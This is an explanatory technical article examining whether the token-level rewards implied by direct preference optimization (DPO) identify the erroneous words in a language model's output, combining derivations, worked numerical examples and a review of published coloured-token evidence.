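# Do the token rewards implied by direct preference optimization point to the errors in a model's output?

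## The token score of a DPO-trained model and the claim that it finds errors

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between whole answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function and needs no sampling from the model during training. Developers of open models widely adopted it from late 2023. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that still used it, though he regards it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best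 one.

As a by-product, DPO training gives a score for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model writes in one step. The score compares the token's probability under the trained model with its probability before training. In 2024 some of DPO's inventors reported that this score picks out the wrong words in an answer, although the training data did not mark where the errors were. If that holds in general, judgements about whole answers, which are easy to collect, contain detailed information about the parts of those answers.

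### Preference pairs, the reference model and the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a judge preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the judge rejected. The judge can be a person, another model or a program. For example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, built pairs for a task in which a model turns questions into database queries. They sampled several solutions to each question, ran the queries, and counted a solution as correct only if its query returned the same records as the known correct one. They then paired a randomly chosen correct solution with a randomly chosen incorrect one. The error in the incorrect query may be a single column name, but the pair does not record where the error is.

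The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, links such pairs to rewards. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

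The reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model from which DPO training starts. Developers have usually fine-tuned it beforehand on good answers. It works as an anchor: the training objective favours answers with a high reward and charges the model for drifting away from the reference model, and a positive constant, beta, sets the price of drifting. The model that balances the two best has an exact formula:

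$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of each answer is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The larger beta is, the closer the model stays to the reference model.

This formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry model, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, produces the DPO loss:

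$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad S(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $S(y)$ is beta times the log ratio of the answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between $S$ for the preferred answer and $S$ for the rejected one, and it falls as that difference grows. As Lambert points out, the model can therefore lower its loss while the preferred answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer loses probability faster.

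### From whole answers to single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The log ratio of a whole answer is therefore exactly the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t c_t, \qquad c_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

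Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $c_t$ is the token's log-ratio credit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, independently arrived at this credit by treating the writing of an answer as a series of decisions with a reward at each step. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) calls a DPO-trained model used as a reward model in this way a DPO-RM.

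A small example with invented probabilities shows the arithmetic. Suppose a notice gives a shop's opening time as nine, and a judge preferred the answer "Shop opens at nine" to "Shop opens at ten". Each word is one token, and beta is 1.

| Token | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the DPO-trained model | Ratio | Log-ratio credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
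| opens | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | +0.095 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 | +0.049 |
| ten | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| nine (in place of "ten") | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.40 | +0.336 |

The credits of the rejected answer add up to −0.772. This is the logarithm of 0.462, the ratio of the probability the trained model gives the whole answer (0.0222) to the probability the reference model gives it (0.048). The preferred answer's credits add up to +0.257. The gap of about 1.03 puts the modelled chance that a judge prefers "nine" at 0.74. Before training, the two models were identical, so every credit was zero and the chance was 0.5.

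Because the two answers share their first three words, those words have the same credit in both and drop out of the loss. The entire gap comes from the last word, so the training signal does single out the wrong word here. Real pairs are seldom like this. Two summaries sampled separately diverge after a few words, and from then on even a word that occurs in both has a different context and can have a different credit. The loss then depends only on the total credit of each answer. If the rejected answer had differed from the first word onward, a credit of −0.772 on "at" and zero everywhere else would have given the same loss.

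### The claim

DPO trains only on which of two answers a judge preferred, but the log-ratio credit is said to identify the words that made the other answer worse. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues supported this claim with Reddit post summaries that they had added errors to. They described the check as qualitative and asked for a larger study.

The token score could plausibly find errors. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) observe in *Se-DPO* that one wrong token can reverse a preference, whereas filler words rarely affect a judge. Across many pairs with different wording, rejected answers may have only their kinds of mistake in common, so a model that fits the preferences well would have to learn to recognize those mistakes. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) offers a theorem that DPO yields the best estimate of how an answer's reward divides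 among its tokens, assuming that this reward is a linear combination of token rewards. The paper concedes that in practice the quality of the training data determines how well this estimate measures a token's contribution.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* raises two objections. First, the credit depends heavily on how probable the trained model finds a token, and a probable token need not be a good one, particularly if training went badly. Second, the reference model can produce outliers. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model and 0.001 after training, its credit at a beta of 1 is +2.30. That is several times larger than any credit in the shop example, although both models are very unlikely to write the token.

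### What would count as finding the error

The literature is inconsistent about whether a high or a low score marks an error. DPO training lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to preferred ones, so a wrong token should have a low log-ratio credit, and a high credit on a wrong token is a miss. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) made the direction unclear by captioning a figure with the rule that darker means higher while describing the errors as highlighted. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) treats high scores inside rejected answers as a sign of risk, because there the trained model places too much confidence in poor text. This is compatible with the formula, since training should have reduced the probability of these tokens and did not, but a detector built on it would flag exactly the tokens that the convention used here counts as sound. Zhao and colleagues use the absolute value of the credit,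 which may measure how much a token matters but treats +0.5 and −0.5 alike, so it cannot separate good tokens from bad ones.

Even with the direction settled, "the score finds the error" can mean that the wrong token's credit is negative, that it is lower than the other tokens' credits in the same answer, or that it is lower than the credit a correct token would have in the same place. A score can pass one of these tests and fail another.

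Negative credit is the easiest criterion to check and the least informative. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that the average credit at a given position, over tokens drawn from the reference model, equals minus beta times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference model and the trained model. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average credit is negative once training has changed the model. Plenty of sound tokens will then have negative credit, as "Shop" does in the table. The zero point also moves with the choice of reference model. In the same authors' training runs on summaries, the average credit of both preferred and rejected answers went down when they fine-tuned the model before DPO, while without the fine-tuning the preferred answers stayed above zero.

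To mark suspect words in a text, one can compare each token's credit with that of the rest of its answer, which removes any shift that affects all tokens equally. In the table, "ten" has the lowest credit of the four words, so the test succeeds there. But tokens in different positions have different contexts, and training changes probabilities for many reasons besides correctness. If judges also liked answers that open with "The shop", the credit of "Shop" could sink below that of "ten" even though "Shop" is not an error. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a small portion of tokens in the vocabulary have very different average probabilities before and after training, and that the differences grow more extreme as the constraint tying the model to its reference weakens. The lowest credit in an answer might thus belong to a word that training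 disfavours everywhere. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a milder failure in one pair of answers, where DPO gave lower credit to several wrong tokens, including the number "13", but its credit was otherwise nearly uniform and did not reflect subtler differences between the answers.

The strictest control is to compare the wrong token with a correct one after the same preceding text, such as "ten" with "nine" after "Shop opens at". Everything that depends on the earlier text, including the expected final outcome up to that point, is then equal for both. This comparison requires a corrected answer, however, so somebody must already know where the error is. Passing it is also weak evidence about the other two. Suppose that the reference model gave "ten" a probability of 0.10 and "nine" 0.50, and that the trained model gives them 0.12 and 0.80.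 The credits are then +0.182 for "ten" and +0.470 for "nine". The wrong word scores below the right one, and the credits rank the pair of answers correctly, with a probability of 0.57. Yet "ten" has positive credit, the highest of any word in its answer, so a reader who coloured the text by credit would take it for the best word there.

### Independent labels and the use of the score in training

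Whether the credit lands on errors depends on localization, which is how well the tokens or steps that a score singles out match those independently labeled as wrong. Three kinds of label are used. An error span is a stretch of text that an annotator has marked as wrong, such as a false date in a summary. A step label is a judgement of whether one step of a worked solution, typically in mathematics, is correct. A hallucination location is the place in an answer where a person has found a statement the model made up.

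The answer matters most to people who use these token rewards for training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually adjusts the model with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and common implementations attach the learned reward only to the last token. Earlier tokens receive only a penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes how, when all tokens share one credit, the penalty for an error spreads over the whole response and credit from other rewards can outweigh it. In its example of a database query, only the selected column is wrong, but a method with shared credit still rewards the entire query.

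Zhong and colleagues fill the gap with log-ratio credit. They first train a model with DPO. During the later PPO training each token then receives

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ is the finished DPO model, $\pi$ is the model now in training, and two constants replace the single beta. The last token additionally receives a reward for the whole answer, which keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short. A reward at every token is called a dense signal, and the same authors prove that it can save a great deal of search. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and answers of length $H$, finding the best answer from whole-answer rewards can take $A^H$ attempts. With token rewards it takes $A^{\min\{\xi+1,\,H\}}$, where $\xi$ is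 a number such that an ideal model gives at least one answer a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more. For two tokens, a length of 20 and $\xi = 4$, that is 32 attempts in place of 1,048,576. The proof takes the token rewards to be correct, though. It sets each one equal to the log probability that the ideal model gives the token.

The harm from misplaced credit depends on how a method uses the credit. In the scheme of Zhong and colleagues, the credits of an answer add up to its total however they are distributed among the tokens, so in principle the goal of training stays the same. Poor localization mainly slows training, because the model receives penalties in the wrong places and has to average them out over many samples. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that punctuation and line breaks can receive much of the credit. A comma with a credit of −0.7 would then receive the same penalty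 as the wrong opening time.

Methods that select or reweight tokens are more vulnerable to token scores that miss an error. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* uses a DPO-trained model to score all the tokens in a preference dataset, then trains a second model on only the tokens ranked as key. The other tokens no longer contribute to the total, so if an incorrect word is among them, the second model gets no direct signal about it.

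## What theory predicts about where the credit falls

Even a DPO-trained model that reproduced the judges' preferences perfectly would not always give its lowest credit to the wrong word. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues worked out each token's log-ratio credit for that ideal case, where training has found the exact optimum for the rewards behind the judges' choices:

$$c_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

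Here $r_t$ is the token's own reward, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before the token, and $s_{t+1}$ is the same text with the token added. $V$ is the prefix value, the expected final outcome given the text so far. It counts only rewards still to come, so it is zero once the answer is complete. The credit is therefore the token's own reward plus the change in $V$ from adding the token. It can be very negative for a harmless word that makes a later error more likely, and only mildly negative for a wrong word if an error was already likely.

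The expectation in $V$ runs over the continuations that the reference model would write. It is an exponential average, where $R$ is the total reward of a continuation:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R/\beta)\big]$$

This average leans towards the good continuations, because the trained model will write those more often than the reference model does.

### The same error on two paths

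Suppose that every answer has two tokens and that beta is 1. The first token is $u$ or $v$, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model, and neither is wrong. The second token is right or wrong. The reference model writes the wrong one with probability 0.1 after $u$ and 0.9 after $v$. One can think of $v$ as the word "born" in a short biography, after which the model has to supply a date that it usually gets wrong, and of $u$ as a word that leads to easier material. An error costs 2, and every other token has a reward of zero. The prefix values are

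$$V(u) = \log(0.9 + 0.1\,e^{-2}) = -0.09, \qquad V(v) = \log(0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-2}) = -1.51$$

and, at the start of the answer, $\log(0.5\,e^{-0.09} + 0.5\,e^{-1.51}) = -0.57$. The relation above then gives the credits of all four possible answers.

| Answer | Credit of the first token | Credit of the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, then right | +0.48 | +0.09 | +0.57 |
| $u$, then wrong | +0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
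| $v$, then right | −0.94 | +1.51 | +0.57 |
| $v$, then wrong | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

No annotator would mark $v$, but its credit is −0.94, and the error after it gets only −0.49. Someone looking for the lowest credit in that answer would pick "born" and miss the false date. On the path through $u$, the error itself gets −1.91 and stands out. The two flawed answers contain the same mistake with the same penalty, and their total credit is the same. But after $v$ an error was already very likely, so most of the loss in prospects came before the error itself.

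Comparing the wrong token with the correct one at the same position avoids this problem, because the gap is exactly 2 on both paths (−0.49 against +1.51, and −1.91 against +0.09). In longer answers, the gap would also include any effect the two tokens have on the text after them.

Beta determines how much of the credit moves from the error back to $v$. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that an exponential average of this kind lies between the plain average over continuations and the value of the best single continuation. It approaches the plain average as beta grows and the best continuation as beta shrinks to zero. In the example, a beta of 10 gives $v$ −0.83 and the error after it −0.22, while a beta of 0.1 gives $v$ −0.16 and the error −1.77. A small beta penalizes drifting from the reference model only lightly, so the ideal model can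 avoid the error after $v$, and writing $v$ does little harm.

The figures for small beta favor error-finding, but they are a poor guide to what a trained model does. To reach the optimum at a beta of 0.1, the probability of the error after $v$ would have to fall by a factor of almost 50 million, and a real training run would probably stop long before that. Small values are common in practice. Yuan and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.05, and Rafailov and colleagues included 0.1 among their settings.

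### Prospects and correctness

The same distinction appears in research on process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, separate whether the current step is correct from the estimated chance of still reaching the correct answer. A common way to label steps automatically is to sample several continuations from each step and check whether they reach the known answer, which measures that chance. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, the result depends on the model that writes the continuations, because a weak model can fail after a correct step and a strong one can recover from a wrong step.

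Zhang and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance. They trained step-scoring models on differently labelled data and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions. Models trained on 860,000 examples labelled from sampled continuations had an average F1 of 40.1. When a language model labelled the steps of the same solutions by judging them directly, the average was 46.5. Training on 264,000 examples labelled by people gave an average of 56.5.

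The ranking reversed on the easiest problems, from the grade-school set GSM8K, where continuation labels gave 74.0 and human labels 68.2. On the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, continuation labels gave 19.8 and human labels 44.3. One plausible reason is that models seldom make mistakes on easy problems, so a low chance of success there usually means that something has already gone wrong. The experiment doesn't test DPO directly, because none of these models used log-ratio credit, but it does show that a score can be informative about the chance of success and still be bad at locating errors.

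More preference pairs would not make the token credits measure correctness instead of prospects. One judge might dock 2 for the error alone, while another gives token rewards equal to the credits in the table, docking 0.94 for "born" and 0.49 for the false date after it. The second judge's total is 0.57 higher for every answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model only differences between totals matter, so the two judges would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding the change in any function of the text so far to the token rewards alters neither the optimal model nor the preferences. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao and colleagues accept that the token reward is not unique, and defend the log ratio as a convention that gives reproducible values for a fixed pair of models.

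### Different credits, same preferences

All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum. The DPO loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' total credits.

Suppose every training pair compares "$u$, then right" with "$v$, then wrong", and judges prefer the first 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. The three models below all fit these data perfectly.

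| Model | $u$ | Right after $u$ | $v$ | Wrong after $v$ | Total, preferred | Total, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | +0.48 | +0.09 | −0.94 | −0.49 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| Change only in the first token | +0.57 | 0 | −1.43 | 0 | +0.57 | −1.43 |
| Change only in the second token | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | −1.90 | +0.10 | −1.90 |

The first two models even agree on each answer's total credit. The second gives the error no credit, because it has only learned to start with $u$, which it now does 88 per cent of the time, and after either opening it continues exactly as the reference model would. The third model puts nearly all the credit on the error, as a user of the score would want, but it fits the data no better than the other two.

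Other pairs could distinguish the three models. If the data also compared "$v$, then right" with "$v$, then wrong", judges would again choose the right answer 88 per cent of the time. The optimum gives that figure, while the second model gives 50 per cent and the third 98 per cent. Only the optimum would fit the true preference rates for every possible pair. But separately sampled answers seldom differ only at the mistake, so the pairs that would distinguish the models are mostly missing from the data.

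### The mismatch between training and use

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* on this gap. They mainly criticize the implicit PRM, a process reward model that has the same log-ratio form as a DPO-trained model but learns from right or wrong final answers instead of preference pairs. They argue that in both cases training constrains the total for a complete answer, but users then read off scores for single tokens or steps. They call these local scores "only weakly identified". The credit may have gone to formatting or to anything else that went along with success in the training data.

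Gao and colleagues keep the log ratio, which they do not blame, and change the training target. At every position in an answer, they take the average log-ratio credit up to that point and train it to be above a margin if the final answer was right, or below minus that margin if it was wrong. Every prefix of a failed solution is therefore labeled "failed", including the prefixes that contain no mistake. They justify this by treating the label as a record of whether one sampled continuation succeeded, which over many samples approximates the chance of success from that prefix. A token's score is the change in the accumulated log ratio from one prefix to the next. In their tests on mathematics, this model located wrong steps better than a DPO-trained one.

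The remedy addresses the weak constraint on single tokens, but not the difference between how a token changes the chance of success and whether it is correct. In the two-token example, the reference model's chance of success is 0.5 at the start, 0.9 after $u$ and 0.1 after $v$. A perfect estimate of these chances would drop by 0.4 at $v$ and by only 0.1 at the error that follows it.

A single token may also change the chance of success too little to detect. Gao and colleagues cut sampled solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens and let the model finish each solution once, which gave 2,500 branches. The prefix value predicted success moderately well (0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the one-token change in value had a correlation of only 0.02 with the result. One completion per branch is a noisy measure, and Gao and colleagues expect that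 a single token rarely decides a long solution. Still, a token-level score so weakly correlated with the outcome would need support from another kind of evidence before anyone relied on it to find errors.

Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the implicit PRM, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the mathematics. They proved that the summed log-ratio credit of a prefix equals the exponential average of the model's scores for the complete answers, taken over all continuations. This holds whatever loss the developers used, because the probabilities of all continuations of a prefix sum to 1. On their reading, a model trained only on final outcomes therefore already contains a step-level reward model, without further training.

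The proof is sound, but the average is over the model's own scores, and it includes continuations that never occurred in training. In the table above, the second model's prefix score after $v$ is −1.43, which is the average of its scores for the two answers that begin with $v$, since it gives both of them −1.43. One of those answers is correct and should have scored +0.57. The model's scores are consistent with each other but wrong, and no pair in its training data would have exposed the mistake.

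### Why the allocation may still be sensible

A language model uses the same parameters to assign credit to every token in every context, and this favours some allocations over others. When one kind of false date recurs across many rejected answers, a single adjustment to avoid it helps with all of them, whereas lowering the probability of each answer's opening would take many adjustments. Liu and colleagues take this optimistic view in their work on database queries. They write that although the supervision covers only whole answers, the model can generalize to some extent and pass the reward on to the key tokens. They support this by citing earlier work by Rafailov, not with a measurement of their own. Rafailov and colleagues are more cautious in their theory, noting that how close the learned credit comes to the true reward depends on the training data.

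An experiment by Yuan and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. Adding step labels to the training of their implicit PRM did not improve it, as one might expect if training on final outcomes had already given the model whatever information the labels contained. But they measured improvement by how well the model picked the best of several complete answers, which does not require locating errors. The step labels also came from sampled continuations, so they were noisy estimates of each step's chance of leading to a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that better labelling or training might have produced a gain.

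The argument from shared parameters also applies to shortcuts. If rejected answers in the training data tend to be longer or to use a particular layout, then lowering the probability of that feature is also a single adjustment, and possibly easier to learn than recognizing false dates. The adjustment a model makes depends on its data and training, and can be identified only by comparing its credits with independent error labels.

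### Predictions for the tests

If trained models come close to the optimum, low credit will often fall before the marked span, on the words that made the error likely. In a mathematical solution, for example, the lowest credit might fall on the choice of an awkward method, a step or two before the first false statement. This should happen mainly with errors that a model made unprompted, because the preceding text usually made them more likely. An error that a researcher inserts by hand into an otherwise sound answer resembles the path through $u$, so the low credit should fall on the error itself. The same model could therefore seem much better at locating errors in edited answers than in its own.

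The prediction can be tested on tokens that change neither the quality of the answer nor its prospects, since these should have credit near zero at the optimum. If a comma or line break of this kind has credit far below zero, that is evidence that the model is far from the optimum, rather than an early sign of an error.

If the preference data do not determine how credit is divided among tokens, two models that rank held-out pairs equally well may give the lowest credit to different tokens. One could test this by training several models on the same pairs from different starting points, matching them for accuracy, and comparing which tokens get the lowest credit in the same answers. Zhao and colleagues report a related instability within a single training run, in which the set of tokens with the largest credits changed considerably between early and late stages. Strong agreement between separately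 trained models would support the optimistic view if they agree on the tokens that annotators marked, since models trained on the same data could also learn the same shortcut.

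## Coloured examples: edited summaries and worked solutions

The first evidence that log-ratio credit points to errors came from a demonstration on three Reddit posts in *From r to Q*. Rafailov and colleagues used the default settings of the public DPO code to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts and pairs of summaries that people had compared. The reference model was Pythia 2.8B after supervised fine-tuning. They then took posts from the test data, wrote errors into a summary of each one, and coloured every token of the original and altered summaries by its credit.

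In the post they discuss most, somebody asked for a salary between 38,000 and 45,000 dollars, was offered 38,000, and wonders whether to negotiate. The correct summary mentions an offer of "38k" for an "entry level position", which the altered summary changes to "250k" and "management position". The second post comes from a former high-school runner who developed shin splints on returning to the sport, and the altered summary contains the words "busted knee". In the third, somebody wants a camera for under 800 dollars that can shoot music videos and is considering a Canon. The error inserted in the summary is "iPhone".

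Rafailov and colleagues reported that the model identified the wrong tokens in all three altered summaries and classified all three pairs correctly. In the salary example, the other tokens kept comparable values, and the score still identified "management position" as an error even though it came after the first error. They took this as a promising sign of "stitching", the ability to combine pieces learned from different examples, which would matter for long tasks such as programming and reasoning. They presented these results only as qualitative evidence.

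Part of the stability in the salary example is automatic, because a token's credit depends only on the prompt and the text before it. The fourteen or so tokens before the amount of the offer therefore have exactly the same credit in both versions. The rest of the summary is informative because about twenty unchanged tokens there follow a false salary. If the false salary had disturbed all their credits, the second error would have been hard to see.

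### Did the wrong words score high or low?

The caption of the salary figure gives the rule "darker is higher," and the errors are highlighted. Taken literally, this means that the wrong words received high credit, as if training on people's preferences had made them more probable.

Other statements in the paper suggest the opposite. The model classified the pair correctly, which presumably means that the correct summary had the higher total credit. If the unchanged words contributed about equally to both totals, "250" and "management" must have had less combined credit than "38" and "entry level". This inference could be wrong, because small changes in twenty other tokens can add up. The errors may have stood out by being pale, or the caption may have reversed the scale. The paper's wording alone does not settle whether the wrong words received positive or negative credit.

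Even if the wrong words did score lower, the comparison is only with the words they replaced. It is strict for "250" and "38", because the preceding text is identical, but looser for "management", because the text before it already contains the false salary. Neither comparison shows that the wrong word had the lowest credit in its summary.

### Pictures in which DPO misses the error

Several later papers used similar pictures to make the opposite point. In each, the researchers compared DPO with their own method, and DPO did worse.

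Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, took mathematics solutions that had reached the right answer, cut them at a random step and let the model continue from there at a raised temperature, which makes its choices more random. They repeated this until a continuation reached a wrong answer. The two solutions in each pair share their opening steps, and the loss covers only what comes after the cut. They trained their model on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones, so it had some information about where the errors were, which plain DPO did not.

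They then coloured parts of five flawed solutions by credit, once with their model and once with a DPO-trained one. One solution turns "4 less than a dozen" into 4 × (12 − 4) instead of 12 − 4. Another writes 101 as 5 times 20, and a third gets the remainder of a sum wrong by adding two numbers that it should have multiplied. Lu and colleagues report that their model highlighted the error in every case and that DPO did not. Their captions repeat the rule that darker means higher, so on a literal reading their own method gave its highest rewards to the mistakes. They presumably did not intend this, but as in the original demonstration, it is unclear whether darker means a higher or lower reward.

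Another weakness is that nobody had marked the wrong tokens independently, so the people who judged whether the colours landed on the error also decided where the error was. In the pencil problem, one of the five examples, Mitchell has 30 pencils, six more than Antonio. The solution uses $x$ for Antonio's number and gives the equation $x + (x + 6) = 30$. The caption describes both the introduction of $x$ and the equation as the error. But introducing $x$ is harmless, since the correct equation, $x + 6 = 30$, also uses it and gives the right answer of 24.

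*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* includes a figure comparing token rewards from a DPO-trained model with those from Q-RM, the reward model the paper proposes. Q-RM learns from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, but it scores tokens with a separate network instead of a ratio of two language-model probabilities. The figure shows one chosen and one rejected solution to a grade-school problem from GSM8K. The DPO-trained model gave large rewards to line breaks in both solutions, but not to "$135", "$7" and "$133". Q-RM gave a high score to the correct "0.05" and a low one to the incorrect "$135". An appendix compares the two models on nine more GSM8K problems.

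When line breaks add equal credit to both solutions, that credit cancels in the DPO loss, so training would not remove it. It is less clear how line breaks came to receive credit. The model could have learned to favour this layout if correct solutions in the training data more often put each step on its own line, but the paper does not test this.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, give a general-instruction example whose prompt lists the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 and asks for the first one in descending order. The pair of answers comes from a held-out part of UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by models of varying quality. It appears to be the pair described in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, where DPO credit dipped at "13" but was otherwise nearly uniform,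 so the two accounts should count as one example. Jiang and colleagues report that their method gave more credit to important words such as "descending order" and effectively penalized incorrect tokens.

Jiang and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, changed the training pairs. They used GPT-4 to correct the rejected answer with as few edits as possible, guided by the preferred answer, and trained on the corrected and uncorrected versions with extra weight on the tokens that differ. This gives the model many pairs that differ mainly at the mistake, which ordinary preference data mostly lack. If its token rewards really do locate errors more precisely, that is some support for the view that the imprecision of plain DPO's rewards comes from its data rather than from the log ratio itself.

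Jiang and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that DPO "simply" adds up the token rewards and so assumes that all tokens contribute equally. This does not follow, because the rewards can differ widely even though the sum gives each the same weight, as they did in the shop-notice example.

### Judging the failures by the standard of error-finding

These pictures were made to judge token rewards for training, which is a broader question than whether the score finds errors. DPO was therefore also faulted for giving too little credit to important correct tokens, which an error detector doesn't need to highlight. In the number-ordering example, DPO gives nearly uniform credit with a dip at "13". That is close to what someone looking for the mistake would want, if the dip is clear enough to see. Although the picture was meant as evidence against DPO, it shows partial success at finding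 the error.

In the GSM8K example, DPO passed over three amounts, but *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* identifies only "$135" as incorrect and describes "$7" and "$133" as key tokens. Missing "$135" is a real failure. The high credit on line breaks would be harmful as a training reward, because the model would learn to write more of them, but it would not mislead someone who looks for errors among the tokens with the lowest credit. Lu and colleagues' pictures, by contrast, concern only errors, and if the captions are right, DPO missed all five.

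| Source | Where the error came from | What the colours show | Method the picture supports | Reported result for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Planted by the researchers in three summaries | Credit, darker for higher | DPO | Found in all three |
| Lu and colleagues | Apparently a model's own, in five mathematics solutions | Credit, darker for higher | Step-Controlled DPO | Missed in all five |
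| *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* | A model's own, in a GSM8K solution | Rewards rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 | Q-RM | Missed, with high credit on line breaks |
| Jiang and colleagues | A model's own, in an answer about ordering numbers | Credit | Their edited pairs and weighted loss | Partly found |

The table is consistent with the theoretical prediction that planted errors are easier to locate than a model's own, but it does not confirm it. The only clear successes are on planted errors, and the outright misses are on errors that nobody planted. But the successes are also the only coloured examples made by DPO's own proponents, the only ones about summaries, and the work of a much smaller model. Pythia has 2.8 billion parameters, while the models in the Q-RM comparison have 70 billion. Any of these differences could explain the pattern. The planted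 errors are also unusually crude, and a score could single out an offer of 250,000 dollars simply because it is improbable after that post.

*T-REG* (2024) compares DPO-derived token scores with scores that a model generates itself, and finds the self-generated ones comparable or better. But it compares them by the quality of the models trained with each, which does not show whether either kind of score identifies the wrong tokens in an output.

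### How colour scales change the picture

The choice of colour scale can make an error stand out or disappear even if the credits stay the same. The rescaling in the Q-RM picture, for example, subtracts the mean from every reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a single extreme token affects the colour of all the others.

Suppose a solution has ten tokens and beta is 0.2, the value used for DPO in that comparison. Eight tokens have a credit of zero. The wrong number has a credit of −0.05, so training made it about 22 per cent less probable. A line break has a credit of +0.30, so training made it about 4.5 times as probable.

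| Token | Credit | Rescaled with the line break | Rescaled without the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tokens | 0 | −0.27 | +0.35 |
| Wrong number | −0.05 | −0.81 | −2.83 |
| Line break | +0.30 | +2.96 | left out |

In both versions, the wrong number has the lowest credit, which marks it as the most suspicious token. Without the line break, it stands out clearly, at nearly three standard deviations below the mean. With the line break, its colour is close to that of the ordinary tokens, and the line break stands out instead. A reader would wrongly conclude that the score did not flag the error. The underlying values would be needed to tell whether this happened with "$135", but an outlying line break would produce the pattern the paper describes, in which line breaks stand out and the amounts do not.

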